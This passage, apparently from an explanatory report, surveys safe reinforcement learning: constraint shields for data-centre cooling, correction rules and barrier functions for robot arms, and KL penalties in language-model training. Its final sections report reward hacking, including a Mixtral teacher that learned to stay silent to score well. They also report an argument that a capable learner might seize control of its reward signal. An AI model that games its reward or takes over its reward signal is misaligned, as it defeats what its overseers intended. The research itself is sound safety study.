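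In Luo and colleagues' tests, the learning controller broke some limits on readings but kept within them most of the time. It did so about as often as the ordinary controller, which also broke some limits that people had set too tightly. The plants handed control back to the ordinary controller during the project, and some of these handovers helped the engineers find faulty sensor data, but Luo and colleagues don't say how many there were. Gamble and Gao describe Google's system as safe and dependable but don't say how often the failover was needed.

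### Choosing the limits and paying for them

Google's operators kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed and accepted smaller savings. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) puts the savings from the earlier advisory system at around 40%, compared with the 30% under direct control. The ten-point difference is only a rough guide to how much the limits reduced savings, because the two systems ran at different times and under different arrangements.

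In the Chinese data centre, limiting the learner's control reduced the savings less. The operator first let the learner control four of the cooling units in each room, then six, then all ten or eleven. The learner saved 14% to 18% with four units, 16% with six and 20% to 21% with all of them.

Even experts found the limits difficult to write. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but had never needed to list every rule in advance. One temperature limit depended on six other values, some measured and some chosen by the managers.

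The first list of constraints was too strict. Sometimes the constraints contradicted each other, so no action could satisfy them all. At other times, the engineers noticed that the ordinary controller was using settings that the learner would also have chosen but was forbidden to use. They worked with Trane to relax those limits. The ordinary controller's behaviour was useful evidence because the plant had already run with those settings. A missing limit is harder to find this way, since nothing blocks the learner and the first sign may be damage.

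The engineers wrote separate rules for how many chillers should run instead of leaving this decision to the learner, because a chiller may switch on or off only once every two hours and the learner's model predicted just 15 minutes ahead. A short lookahead also caused trouble for the probabilistic shields.

A limit on a reading is also only as reliable as the sensor. In one plant, the main thermometer was used to check that the water met its 45°F limit, and a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher. The learner learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which saved energy and still kept the main reading at 45°F. If the main thermometer had been the faulty one, the water would have been 2°F too warm and no check would have detected it.

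### Who presses the button

Operators often keep the final decision at first. At a chiller plant owned by the drug company Merck, staff carried out the learner's recommendations by hand and explained why they rejected some, which helped the engineers improve the learner. Phaidra reports savings of 16.2% over the month-long trial in 2021. *LC-Opt* (2025), a set of simulated cooling tasks, includes a plan for an intermediate stage called shadow mode, in which the learner makes decisions from live data but the program only logs them for comparison with the existing controller's. The learner then controls less important equipment under supervision.

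*Deploying Reinforcement Learning based Economizer Optimization at Scale* (Cui, Yap and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger project at Amazon, in which the learner only recommends when more than 10,000 rooftop cooling units should use outside air. Its two settings can vary only within fixed ranges, but building operators still reviewed and entered each one by hand, partly because they did not yet trust the algorithm and partly for security. A connection that let the program change these settings would also give access to more critical ones that could shut a unit down completely.

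Operators still use both direct control and advice-only systems. Phaidra and CoreWeave are extending direct control across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled data centres. In October 2026, another operator, Aligned, was installing a different Phaidra product that can read the plant's data and advise staff but can't change any settings (Salivio, 2026, *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations*).

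## A robot arm: one demonstration combined with geometric rules

Unlike a cooling plant, a robot arm learning to push a plug into a socket usually has no ordinary controller that can take over when the learner fails, so in many experiments a person watches the arm and corrects it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced that person with a single recorded demonstration and a few rules about distances and angles. Their system, AutoSERL, learned six tasks on real robot arms in 8 to 45 minutes each.

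The learner receives two camera images, the arm's position and the forces on it. Each action is a small movement and rotation of the gripper. The learner gets a reward only when the task succeeds, which random movements rarely achieve. A slightly wrong angle can jam the plug against the socket.

### Keeping demonstrations in memory

Many learning programs store every step they take in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. The buffer has limited room, so new steps eventually overwrite the oldest. If engineers load recorded demonstrations only at the start, the program's own steps soon outnumber and then replace them.

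Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, kept the recordings permanently and gave them a bonus that made the program sample them more often. The learner also trained on the recordings alone before its first action. This stage had to deal with actions the teacher never took, whose estimated values have no evidence behind them. Hester and colleagues added a penalty for any estimate that comes too close to the teacher's:

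penalty = max [Q(s, a) + margin] − Q(s, teacher's action)

The maximum is over all actions a, and the margin is zero for the teacher's action and 0.8 for every other action. If the teacher's action has a value of 1.0 and an untried one has a value of 1.5, the penalty is 1.5 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 1.3. The penalty is zero once the untried action's value is at least 0.8 below the teacher's.

On 41 of 42 Atari games, this learner scored higher in its first million steps than a similar one trained without demonstrations, and the other learner took 83 million steps on average to catch up. It beat the best human recording in 14 games, while pure imitation did worse than the human in every game. Filling the buffer with recordings only at the start gave worse results in both games tested, but that version also lacked the penalty and the early training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping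 the recordings. In the hardest games, the program sampled the demonstrations more often as training went on, which suggests that they stay useful long after the start.

Vecerik, Hester and colleagues applied the idea to robot arms in *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (2017). A real arm learned to push a flexible clip into a housing from 100 demonstrations, which took 10 to 15 minutes of robot time. In simulation, where a jammed clip does no damage, a single demonstration was enough for the same task.

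AutoSERL extends *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package that keeps demonstrations and the learner's own steps in separate buffers and takes half of every training batch from each. With 2,000 demonstration steps and 18,000 of the learner's own, sampling from one combined buffer would give the demonstrations 10% of each batch instead of 50%. Starting from 20 demonstrations, SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of three tasks. When inserting a part into a circuit board, it succeeded about ten times as often as a policy cloned from 100 demonstrations.

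For harder tasks, Luo, Xu and colleagues added a person who takes over with a 3D mouse when the arm gets stuck or is about to go wrong (*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). These corrections go into both buffers, while the learner's own steps go only into its own. Their system, HIL-SERL, learned most tasks in 1 to 2.5 hours, including fitting memory cards and assembling furniture, though fitting a timing belt took six hours. They advise against long takeovers that finish the task, because the learner then overestimates the value of the situations that came before the takeover.

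### What the single demonstration supplies

Liu and colleagues examined why people intervene during HIL-SERL training. People step in when the arm hovers around one spot with ever smaller movements, drifts away from the target because its value estimates are wrong, is about to hit an obstacle, or has jammed against the target.

The researchers' rules cover these cases with one recorded demonstration. The program can steer the gripper back to the recorded path, which the person recording it keeps a safe distance from obstacles. The researchers also mark a safe place on the path to retreat to and a later point where the held object is in stable contact with its target. The recorded steps go into the demonstration buffer, and the program adds its own corrections to both buffers during training.

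At each step, an enforcer compares the gripper's position with a short stretch of the path, called the window:

1. It finds the point in the window nearest to the gripper. If that point is within 2 cm, the learner keeps control.
2. Otherwise it compares the direction to that point with the forward direction of the path. If the angle is more than 90°, the point lies behind the gripper and the learner keeps control.
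3. If the angle is 90° or less, the enforcer moves the gripper towards the point until it is within 0.5 cm, and then hands control back.

Suppose the path runs straight down to a socket and the gripper is 3 cm to one side. If the nearest point in the window is 1 cm lower than the gripper, the angle is about 72° and the enforcer corrects the arm. If that point is 1 cm higher than the gripper, the angle is about 108° and the enforcer does nothing, because the correction would undo progress. The window moves forward by one point per step, so an arm that hovers soon falls behind the window, and the enforcer pulls it along.

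To detect a jammed arm, the program also tracks which point on the whole path is nearest to the gripper. If that point has moved less than 0.5 cm in 20 steps and lies between the two marked points, the program treats the arm as stuck. It moves the arm back to the safe point and replays the recorded movement from there to the point of contact, where the learner takes over again.

Once the learner completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the program switches off all these corrections for the rest of training. The demonstration is probably not the best way to do the task, and constant correction would keep the learner close to it.

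Each task also has a fixed range of movement. For the plug, the gripper can move 3 cm to either side along each horizontal axis, 16 cm down and 1 cm up, a space of about 0.6 litres. It can rotate only about 0.6° in either direction around each axis. People set these limits before learning starts, which rules out most useless or dangerous movements.

The rules do not describe the obstacles. Corrections begin only when the gripper is more than 2 cm off the path, and on one of the two arms a single action can add another centimetre along each axis. Whoever records the demonstration would therefore need to leave more than 3 cm of clearance. Even then, an arm that has strayed gets no correction if the nearest point on the path lies behind it.

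### Results on six tasks

Liu and colleagues used a Franka arm for the two insertion tasks and a UR5 arm with a robotic hand for the other four. They tested each finished policy 50 times with all corrections switched off. AutoSERL succeeded every time on all six tasks. SERL and HIL-SERL started from 20 demonstrations each, and SERL trained for as long as AutoSERL did. Behaviour cloning used 1 to 20 demonstrations, depending on the task. MILES is an imitation method designed for a single demonstration.

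| Task | AutoSERL, minutes to 50/50 | HIL-SERL, minutes to 50/50 | SERL successes | Cloning successes | MILES successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB connector | 8 | 6 | 20/50 | 5/50 | 0/50 |
| Insert a plug | 8 | 8 | 0/50 | 2/50 | 33/50 |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 | 0/50 | 37/50 | 42/50 |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 | 60 | 6/50 | 38/50 | 1/50 |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 | 70 | 0/50 | 0/50 | 2/50 |
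| Open a drawer with a hook | 45 | 45 | 0/50 | 35/50 | 0/50 |

Over all six tasks, AutoSERL needed 154 minutes and HIL-SERL needed 237, even though HIL-SERL also had a person correcting the arm. Part of that gap may depend on how well the person made the corrections. A method that succeeds fifty times in a row could still have a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

The main comparison kept the layout of each task the same, which suits a method that relies on one recorded path. In a separate test, the researchers varied the plug's starting position by up to 3 cm in each horizontal direction and added a planned movement from there to the start of the recording. With the corrections left on throughout training, AutoSERL still learned faster and more steadily than SERL. The researchers also repeated the plug task with five random seeds, and the success rate reached or came close to 100% each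 time.

A policy trained from one deliberately imperfect demonstration of the plug task completed the task in 54 steps, compared with 99 in the demonstration.

People still marked each success or failure to provide the reward, so AutoSERL automates the corrections but not all of the supervision. Liu and colleagues don't report how many collisions occurred, so their results are better evidence that the rules speed up learning than that the rules prevent damage.

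### Removing one part at a time

Without the sliding window, the learner needed more steps to reach 100% success on the two insertion tasks. Removing only the replay mechanism hurt performance more, making the learner worse than plain SERL, because the window could guide the arm into positions where it was close to jamming, and the arm had no help in getting out.

When the researchers kept the corrections on throughout training for the drawer task, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined. They attribute the decline to the learner's growing reliance on corrections and to false alarms, in which the program flagged small, careful movements as a jam. Switching the corrections off at a threshold of 50 interventions worked less well than at ten, because the learner lost its guidance too soon.

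The distances also need tuning. On the plug task, starting corrections at 0.5 cm or 4 cm worked less well than starting at 2 cm.

Every task here involves one held object and one target. Liu and colleagues expect the replay to fail on tasks that can go wrong in many ways, since a single recording contains only one way to recover. Other researchers still use people for such tasks. *ReF-HIL* (September 2026) trained an arm on five tasks, including handling deformable objects, with 20 demonstrations and human corrections for each.

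### Choosing the nearest permitted action

AutoSERL's enforcer acts only after the arm has strayed. An enforcer can also check every action before the arm carries it out, as the water tank's shield does. The tank's valve has only two settings, but an arm's speed can take any value in a range, so the enforcer needs a rule for choosing a replacement for a forbidden action. It usually picks the permitted action nearest to the one the learner proposed.

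Suppose the learner requests 0.5 metres a second towards a wall and 0.3 along it, and the limit towards the wall is currently 0.2. The enforcer looks for the speeds u₁ and u₂ that minimise

(u₁ − 0.5)² + (u₂ − 0.3)², subject to u₁ ≤ 0.2

The answer is 0.2 towards the wall and 0.3 along it. Stopping the arm would also be safe, but it would prevent the harmless movement along the wall.

SERL applies a similar limit to force. Its learner picks a target position ten times a second, and a controller updating 1,000 times a second pulls the arm towards the target like a spring. If the spring's stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre and the target lies 3 cm inside a table, the arm would press down with 30 newtons. To prevent this, the controller keeps the target within a fixed distance of the arm's current position. If that distance is 2 mm, the spring force is at most 2 newtons, plus a bounded amount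 from damping.

Limiting the learner's own actions to 2 mm would make every movement through open air extremely slow. Applying the same limit in the fast controller allows up to 100 × 2 mm = 20 cm of movement per action, because the target moves on as the arm follows it. When the arm touches something, it can't follow the target, so the force stays low.

### Control barrier functions

A fixed speed limit is too strict far from the wall and may be too loose close to it. A control barrier function makes the limit depend on the remaining safety margin. Engineers define a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is zero or positive when the robot is safe, and then require

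rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number that they choose. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the rule doesn't simply forbid h from decreasing. An arm under that rule could never approach the wall at all, even from the other side of the room.

Let h be the distance to the wall minus a margin of 0.1 metres, and let α be 1 per second. At 0.3 metres from the wall, h is 0.2. Moving towards the wall at speed v reduces h at the rate v, so the rule becomes

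−v ≥ −0.2, or v ≤ 0.2

and the enforcer cuts the requested 0.5 metres a second to 0.2. At 1.1 metres from the wall the limit is 1 metre a second, so the request passes unchanged. At 0.1 metres the limit is zero. If the learner keeps requesting 0.5 from the 0.3-metre point, h shrinks from 20 cm to about 7 cm after one second and 1 cm after three, but never reaches zero. A larger α would let the arm approach faster and brake later.

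In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) combined this rule with performance goals in one calculation, intended for cars, that a controller can repeat in real time. The calculation is fast if the robot's motion depends linearly on its controls, because finding the nearest permitted action is then a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that can be solved efficiently.

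In *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions*, Li and Belta (2019) connected the method to written rules like those for the tank. For example, a robot might be forbidden to enter region A before visiting region C. Their program translates the rule into an automaton that determines which regions are off limits at each stage. A barrier function then keeps a simulated robot out of those regions.

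The wall example assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. If the arm is moving at 0.5 metres a second and has to slow to 0.2 within a tenth of a second, it must decelerate at 3 metres per second squared. If its motors can manage only 2, no action satisfies both the rule and the motor limits. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) presents tests that identify in advance the states from which a permitted action will always exist. The tests apply to robots with linear dynamics and have much the same purpose as the tank's winning region.

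### When the model of the robot is incomplete

Guerrier and colleagues note that basic barrier functions require a model of the robot and its surroundings. In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) began with a rough model and used a Gaussian process to learn the rest. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that gives each prediction an uncertainty, which is larger where there is less data.

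Their version of the rule compares one step with the next:

h at the next step ≥ (1 − η) × h now

With η = 0.1 and h = 20 cm, the arm may use up at most 2 cm of margin per step. At ten steps a second, this limit is again 0.2 metres a second. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.4 cm, the enforcer reserves two standard deviations, or 0.8 cm, which leaves 1.2 cm per step. More data reduces the uncertainty and brings the limit back towards 2 cm.

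When the motors can't satisfy the rule, the program accepts the smallest possible shortfall. A shortfall of up to 0.5 cm at every step could take the arm 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 cm past the safe boundary. Cheng and colleagues prove that the system stays within this wider boundary with high probability if the shortfall never exceeds its assumed maximum inside it. In simulations of a balancing pendulum and a car following other cars, their learner stayed safe throughout training and learned faster than standard methods.

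Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, drop the rough model and learn all of the dynamics from data. Their method instead needs a simple backup controller and a region in which that controller is known to keep the robot indefinitely. Like SOOPER, the program checks each action by predicting what would happen if the backup controller took over afterwards, here for a fixed number of steps. It allows the learner's action only if every predicted state is safe and the last one lies inside the region. Otherwise it uses the backup controller's action instead of looking for the nearest permitted one.

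Each prediction is a range. With an accepted risk of one in 100,000 per check, the range extends about 4.3 standard deviations from the average. If the average prediction puts the arm 5 cm from a wall, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the closest plausible distance is 0.7 cm and the action passes. With a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, the range reaches the wall and the action fails. The program calculates these ranges with formulas. Random simulation would need about 460,000 runs without an accident before every action to establish such a small risk with 99% confidence.

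The risks of the individual checks add up to at most 1% over 1,000 steps. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, predictions that are close to normally distributed and accurate uncertainty estimates from the model. Early in training, the uncertainty estimates were inaccurate and some violations occurred. By the end of training, the shielded learner had no violations in any of ten simulated tasks. In seven of them, it earned the highest or joint highest reward among the methods with no violations.

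Safety reduced the reward in some tasks. When a cart had to balance a pole while moving at a target speed, the shielded learner earned 31 points. Constrained Policy Optimization earned 152, but it was safe only 98% of the time. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot should hop forward, the robot stayed upright for the full 1,000 steps, but the backup controller acted at every step, so the learner never controlled it. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method depends heavily on a good backup controller and a large enough safe region.

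### What each method must know about the robot

| Method | What people must supply | What the method guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSERL | One demonstration clear of obstacles, two marked points, distance thresholds and a range of movement | Nothing formal |
| SERL's force limit | The controller's stiffness and damping, and an acceptable force | A limit on the force from the controller's spring and damping |
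| Basic barrier function | The equations of motion and a function h | The robot stays safe if the model is correct and a permitted action exists |
| Cheng and colleagues | A rough model and a function h | Safety with high probability, within a boundary that may be wider than intended |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | The safe states, a backup controller and a region where it works | Safety with high probability once the learned model is accurate |

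AutoSERL requires the least technical knowledge, and the methods with guarantees would be hard to apply to its tasks. A barrier function for inserting a plug would need the exact position of the socket and a model of the contact between them. Goodall and Belardinelli warn that Gaussian processes take a lot of computation beyond about 20 state variables, and even a small camera image contains thousands of values. An enforcer could still use the gripper's measured position, as AutoSERL's does, to keep it away from a wall or table while the learner uses the images to learn how to handle contact.

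## Language models: human-written answers as the start of training

Nobody can write a rule for a helpful or truthful answer that is comparable to a limit on how hard a robot arm presses, so developers of large language models have relied on demonstrations. People write good answers, the model learns to imitate them, and reinforcement learning starts from that trained model.

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy gives a probability to each possible next token. A base model has only learned to predict the next token in a large collection of web pages and books, so it continues whatever text it receives and may follow a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer by raising the probability of each token in human-written answers. This is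 behaviour cloning, and here too an early mistake can lead the model into text that no demonstration covers.

During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. A bad answer at this stage usually harms nobody, because only a program reads it. But the finished model may have learned to earn high rewards in ways nobody wanted.

### Thirteen thousand human demonstrations

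Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote answers to 12,725 prompts. The contractors had written 11,295 of these prompts themselves, and the rest came from customers. GPT-3 learned to imitate the answers.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict which of two answers they would prefer.
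3. The model from step 1 then answered about 31,000 customer prompts and trained with PPO to earn high scores from the reward model. A penalty discouraged it from moving far from its starting point, the reference model.

The demonstrations were mostly short, and half of the answers to prompts written by contractors had 18 tokens or fewer. Even so, contractors preferred the cloned model's answers to GPT-3's, including when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples. Reinforcement learning improved the answers further. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the cloned model 73% of the time and to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. In tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but it was no less biased.

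The choice of demonstrations mattered more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from public collections of language tasks, such as classifying text. Contractors preferred this model's answers to the cloned model's less than 30% of the time, because customers mostly wanted other things, such as drafts and ideas.

The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. While producing training data, they were told to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, and this order changed only in the final evaluation. A model that imitates the contractors' training data perfectly will reproduce the priorities in that data.

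### Training with and without initial examples

Fine-tuning on demonstrations became standard practice, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. The Chinese company DeepSeek tested training without it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models built on the same base model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly with reinforcement learning, but first fine-tuned R1 on a few thousand worked examples. The researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what a model could discover.

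R1-Zero trained on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions and coding tasks. It received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places. For each question it wrote 16 answers, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Over 10,400 steps, its success rate on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

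| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the first examples | R1 after its first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |
| School mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
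| Competitive programming (Codeforces rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 2029 |

The examples greatly improved how well the model followed instructions. After imitating them, R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on mathematics and science, and it never caught up on the olympiad or the science questions. The final column doesn't isolate the effect of the first examples, because R1 later imitated about 800,000 further samples and had a second round of reinforcement learning. The third column is a closer comparison, though R1 was by then also rewarded for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced its performance.

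R1-Zero was given no deliberate demonstrations, but its base model had already learned to imitate many that were in its training data by accident. The base model had learned from a great deal of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek's researchers noticed that some of the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

### Who writes the examples

R1-Zero produced most of the raw material for R1's first training examples. It answered thousands of questions several times each, and a program kept the answers that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it, using the annotators' versions as a guide, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, tidied the text and translated reasoning that had switched into another language.

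Models also wrote most of the 800,000 later samples. About 600,000 were correct solutions from R1's first round of reinforcement learning. The other 200,000 or so, which covered writing, translation and similar tasks, reused part of DeepSeek-V3's training data, and DeepSeek-V3 added reasoning to some of them. InstructGPT had imitated human demonstrations, but R1's solutions came from reinforcement learning, and people mostly edited and checked them.

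*GLM-5* (2026), the report on another Chinese model, found that training only on model-written answers tends to produce wordy, formulaic text, so the developers added answers by human experts to anchor style and quality. In the last stage of training, earlier versions of the model acted as teachers. The learner wrote answers, and the probability it gave each token was compared with the teachers' probabilities. As in DAgger, the learner therefore gets guidance on states it reaches by itself.

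### A price for leaving the reference model

A reward model is only an estimate of what people want. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) explains that a large language model can quickly find shortcuts that raise its score while its real performance gets worse. The usual remedy is to charge the learner for moving away from the reference model:

maximise: average reward − β × divergence

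The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ:

divergence = average of ln(policy's probability ÷ reference model's probability)

The average is over answers that the policy writes. If the policy gives every answer the same probability as the reference model does, each ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If the policy always gives one particular answer, and the reference model gives that answer with probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p) nats. A divergence of 10 nats therefore lets the policy always give an answer that the reference model would give once in about 22,000 attempts.

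The best policy for this objective has a simple form. For one prompt, let π(y) be the policy's probability for answer y, ref(y) the reference model's probability and r(y) the reward. The objective is

J = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y) / ref(y))]

Since r(y) equals β ln e^(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J = −β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / [ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)])

The terms in square brackets don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a new distribution:

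π*(y) = ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J = β ln Z − β × (divergence of π from π*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) gives a version of this standard proof.

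### From 1% to 60%

Suppose the reference model gives a certain answer 1% of the time. The reward model scores it 5 points above all the others, which get zero, and β is 1. The factor e⁵ is about 148, so

0.01 × 148.4 = 1.484 for this answer

0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for all the others together

1.484 / (1.484 + 0.99) = 60%

The divergence is

0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.01) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.99) = 2.1 nats

The policy gets an average reward of 3.0 minus a penalty of 2.1, for a total of 0.9. Leaving the answer's probability at 1% would give a total of 0.05, and always giving the answer would get a reward of 5 minus a penalty of 4.6, for a total of 0.4.

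This is an improvement if the answer deserves its score, but if the reward model has overrated a harmful answer, training has made that answer sixty times as common even though the penalty applied throughout. The penalty isn't a constraint in the sense used for shields, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. The logarithm also keeps the penalty for rare behaviour low. An answer that the reference model gives once in a million attempts needs an advantage of only 13.8 points to reach 50%.

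An answer with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward, but language models give almost every possible text some tiny probability.

β has a large effect. At β = 10, the answer in the example would rise only to 1.6%, and at β = 0.5 it would reach 99.6%. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02, so an advantage of 0.1 on their reward model's scale would multiply an answer's relative probability by 148. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert describes an early alternative to a fixed β. Developers chose a target divergence, and a program raised β by up to 2% per update when the model had moved too far and lowered it when the model hadn't moved far enough. Some algorithms for limiting average cost adjust their penalty in a similar way.

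DeepSeek set β at 0.001. It also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, because the researchers expected long training to take the policy far from its start. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) analyses an idealised version in which each round's best policy becomes the next reference. In the example, a second round would multiply the odds by 148 again and raise the answer's probability from 60% to 99.6%. A moving reference limits how fast the policy changes but not how much it changes in total.

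### Why closeness to an imitation may not be enough

The reference model is only an imperfect imitation of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to such an imitation while doing things that people would never do.

Suppose that people never give the answer in the example, but the imitation gives it 1% of the time. The divergence from people to the imitation is ln(1/0.99), or 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. The trained policy gives the answer 60% of the time, and the divergence from it to the imitation is 2.1 nats. But the divergence from the trained policy to people is infinite, because people never give that answer. Training the imitation reduces the divergence from people to the imitation, and the penalty limits the divergence from the trained policy to the imitation, but neither controls the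 divergence from the trained policy to people.

A careful imitator has good reason to leave some probability on things people never do. In an unfamiliar situation, it has no recordings to tell it what they would do, so it can't rule much out. Cohen and colleagues make this precise for an ideal imitator that considers every possible program as an explanation of people's behaviour and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. Suppose that a situation E occurs for the first time. They prove that for any target below the highest achievable reward, some policy is predicted to exceed the target while its total divergence from the imitator stays below a constant multiple of

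K(reward) + K(E) + K(target) + d

K is the length of the shortest program that does a given task. For K(reward), the task is to compute the reward function. For K(E), it is to recognise the situation. For K(target), it is to compute a number that combines the target with the probability the imitator assigned to everything so far. The small constant d accounts for the code that searches for a policy.

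For the proof, take any program that describes how people behave and add a clause: once E occurs, switch to the policy that earns a nearly maximal reward. Because E has never occurred, the old and new programs have predicted all the recordings equally well, and the imitator can prefer the old one only because it is shorter. If the clause took just 20 bits, the new program would keep at least 1/2²⁰, or about a millionth, of the old one's weight. A learner that follows the clause then pays at most

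20 × ln 2 = 13.9 nats

This penalty applies only once, however long the behavior continues. A real clause would be longer, but the penalty still wouldn't grow with time.

More demonstrations help very little. They make new situations rarer, so the simplest new situation still to come takes a longer program to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this program grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets.

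The theorem matters for safety if policies with nearly maximal reward are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues expect such policies to be dangerous when the learner is very capable, because it might get the most reward by taking control of the reward signal itself. They still prefer the KL divergence to total variation distance, another common measure. With a limit on total variation distance, only reward-maximising actions would become more likely, even if the reference policy imitated trusted people perfectly.

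### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy played a student in a written conversation, and the learner played the teacher. The learner started from the same base model, which also served as the reference. After each student reply, a small program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the learner's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

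In early attempts, a fixed penalty was either too strong for the learner to start learning or too weak once it found a rewarding strategy. The researchers therefore built a policy whose divergence over the whole conversation can't exceed a set limit, and tried limits of 10 and 20 nats.

With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then fell silent too, and each empty reply counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the reference model itself predicted silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it managed the same strategy only some of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, divergence per token was lower, but silence was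 about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. Divergence per token was therefore a misleading measure of how much the behaviour had changed.

A language model judge preferred the untrained teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat policy and in 89% with the 20-nat policy. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the 10-nat policy was more than 10 nats from real teachers, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the imitation.

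That figure is a guess, and the experiment used one opening text and only three usable training runs for each budget. Mixtral is also far from the ideal imitator in the theorem. The result still supports the argument's central step, that a learner can take a one-time penalty to switch an imitator into a simple pattern that people wouldn't follow, but it doesn't show a dangerous strategy.

### An imitator that asks for help

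The proposed remedy changes the reference. A pessimistic imitator keeps every explanation of people's behaviour that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. For example, two explanations might remain:

| Action | First explanation | Second explanation | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Ask what the user meant | 30% | 35% | 30% |
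| Say nothing | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The last column adds up to 90%, and the imitator asks a person for help in the remaining 10% of cases. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the two explanations and assign some probability to silence.

If the true explanation is among those kept, the pessimistic probability of an action is never higher than the probability that the people would take it. Any policy within a given divergence of this imitator is therefore also within that divergence of the people, and anything they would never do stays at probability zero. With a suitable setting, the true explanation stays in the set with any chosen probability below 1. The chance that the imitator asks for help shrinks towards zero over time, as it does for Plaut and colleagues' algorithm.

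Nobody has built such an imitator for a language model, because the exact calculation is intractable. Several networks could approximate the set of explanations, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the networks might miss the explanation that matters. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour may limit how far a system can surpass people.

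### Objections and other remedies

One objection is that the theorem concerns an imitator that no computer can run. Cohen and colleagues reply that this imitator represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure would be a warning about real systems as they become more careful.

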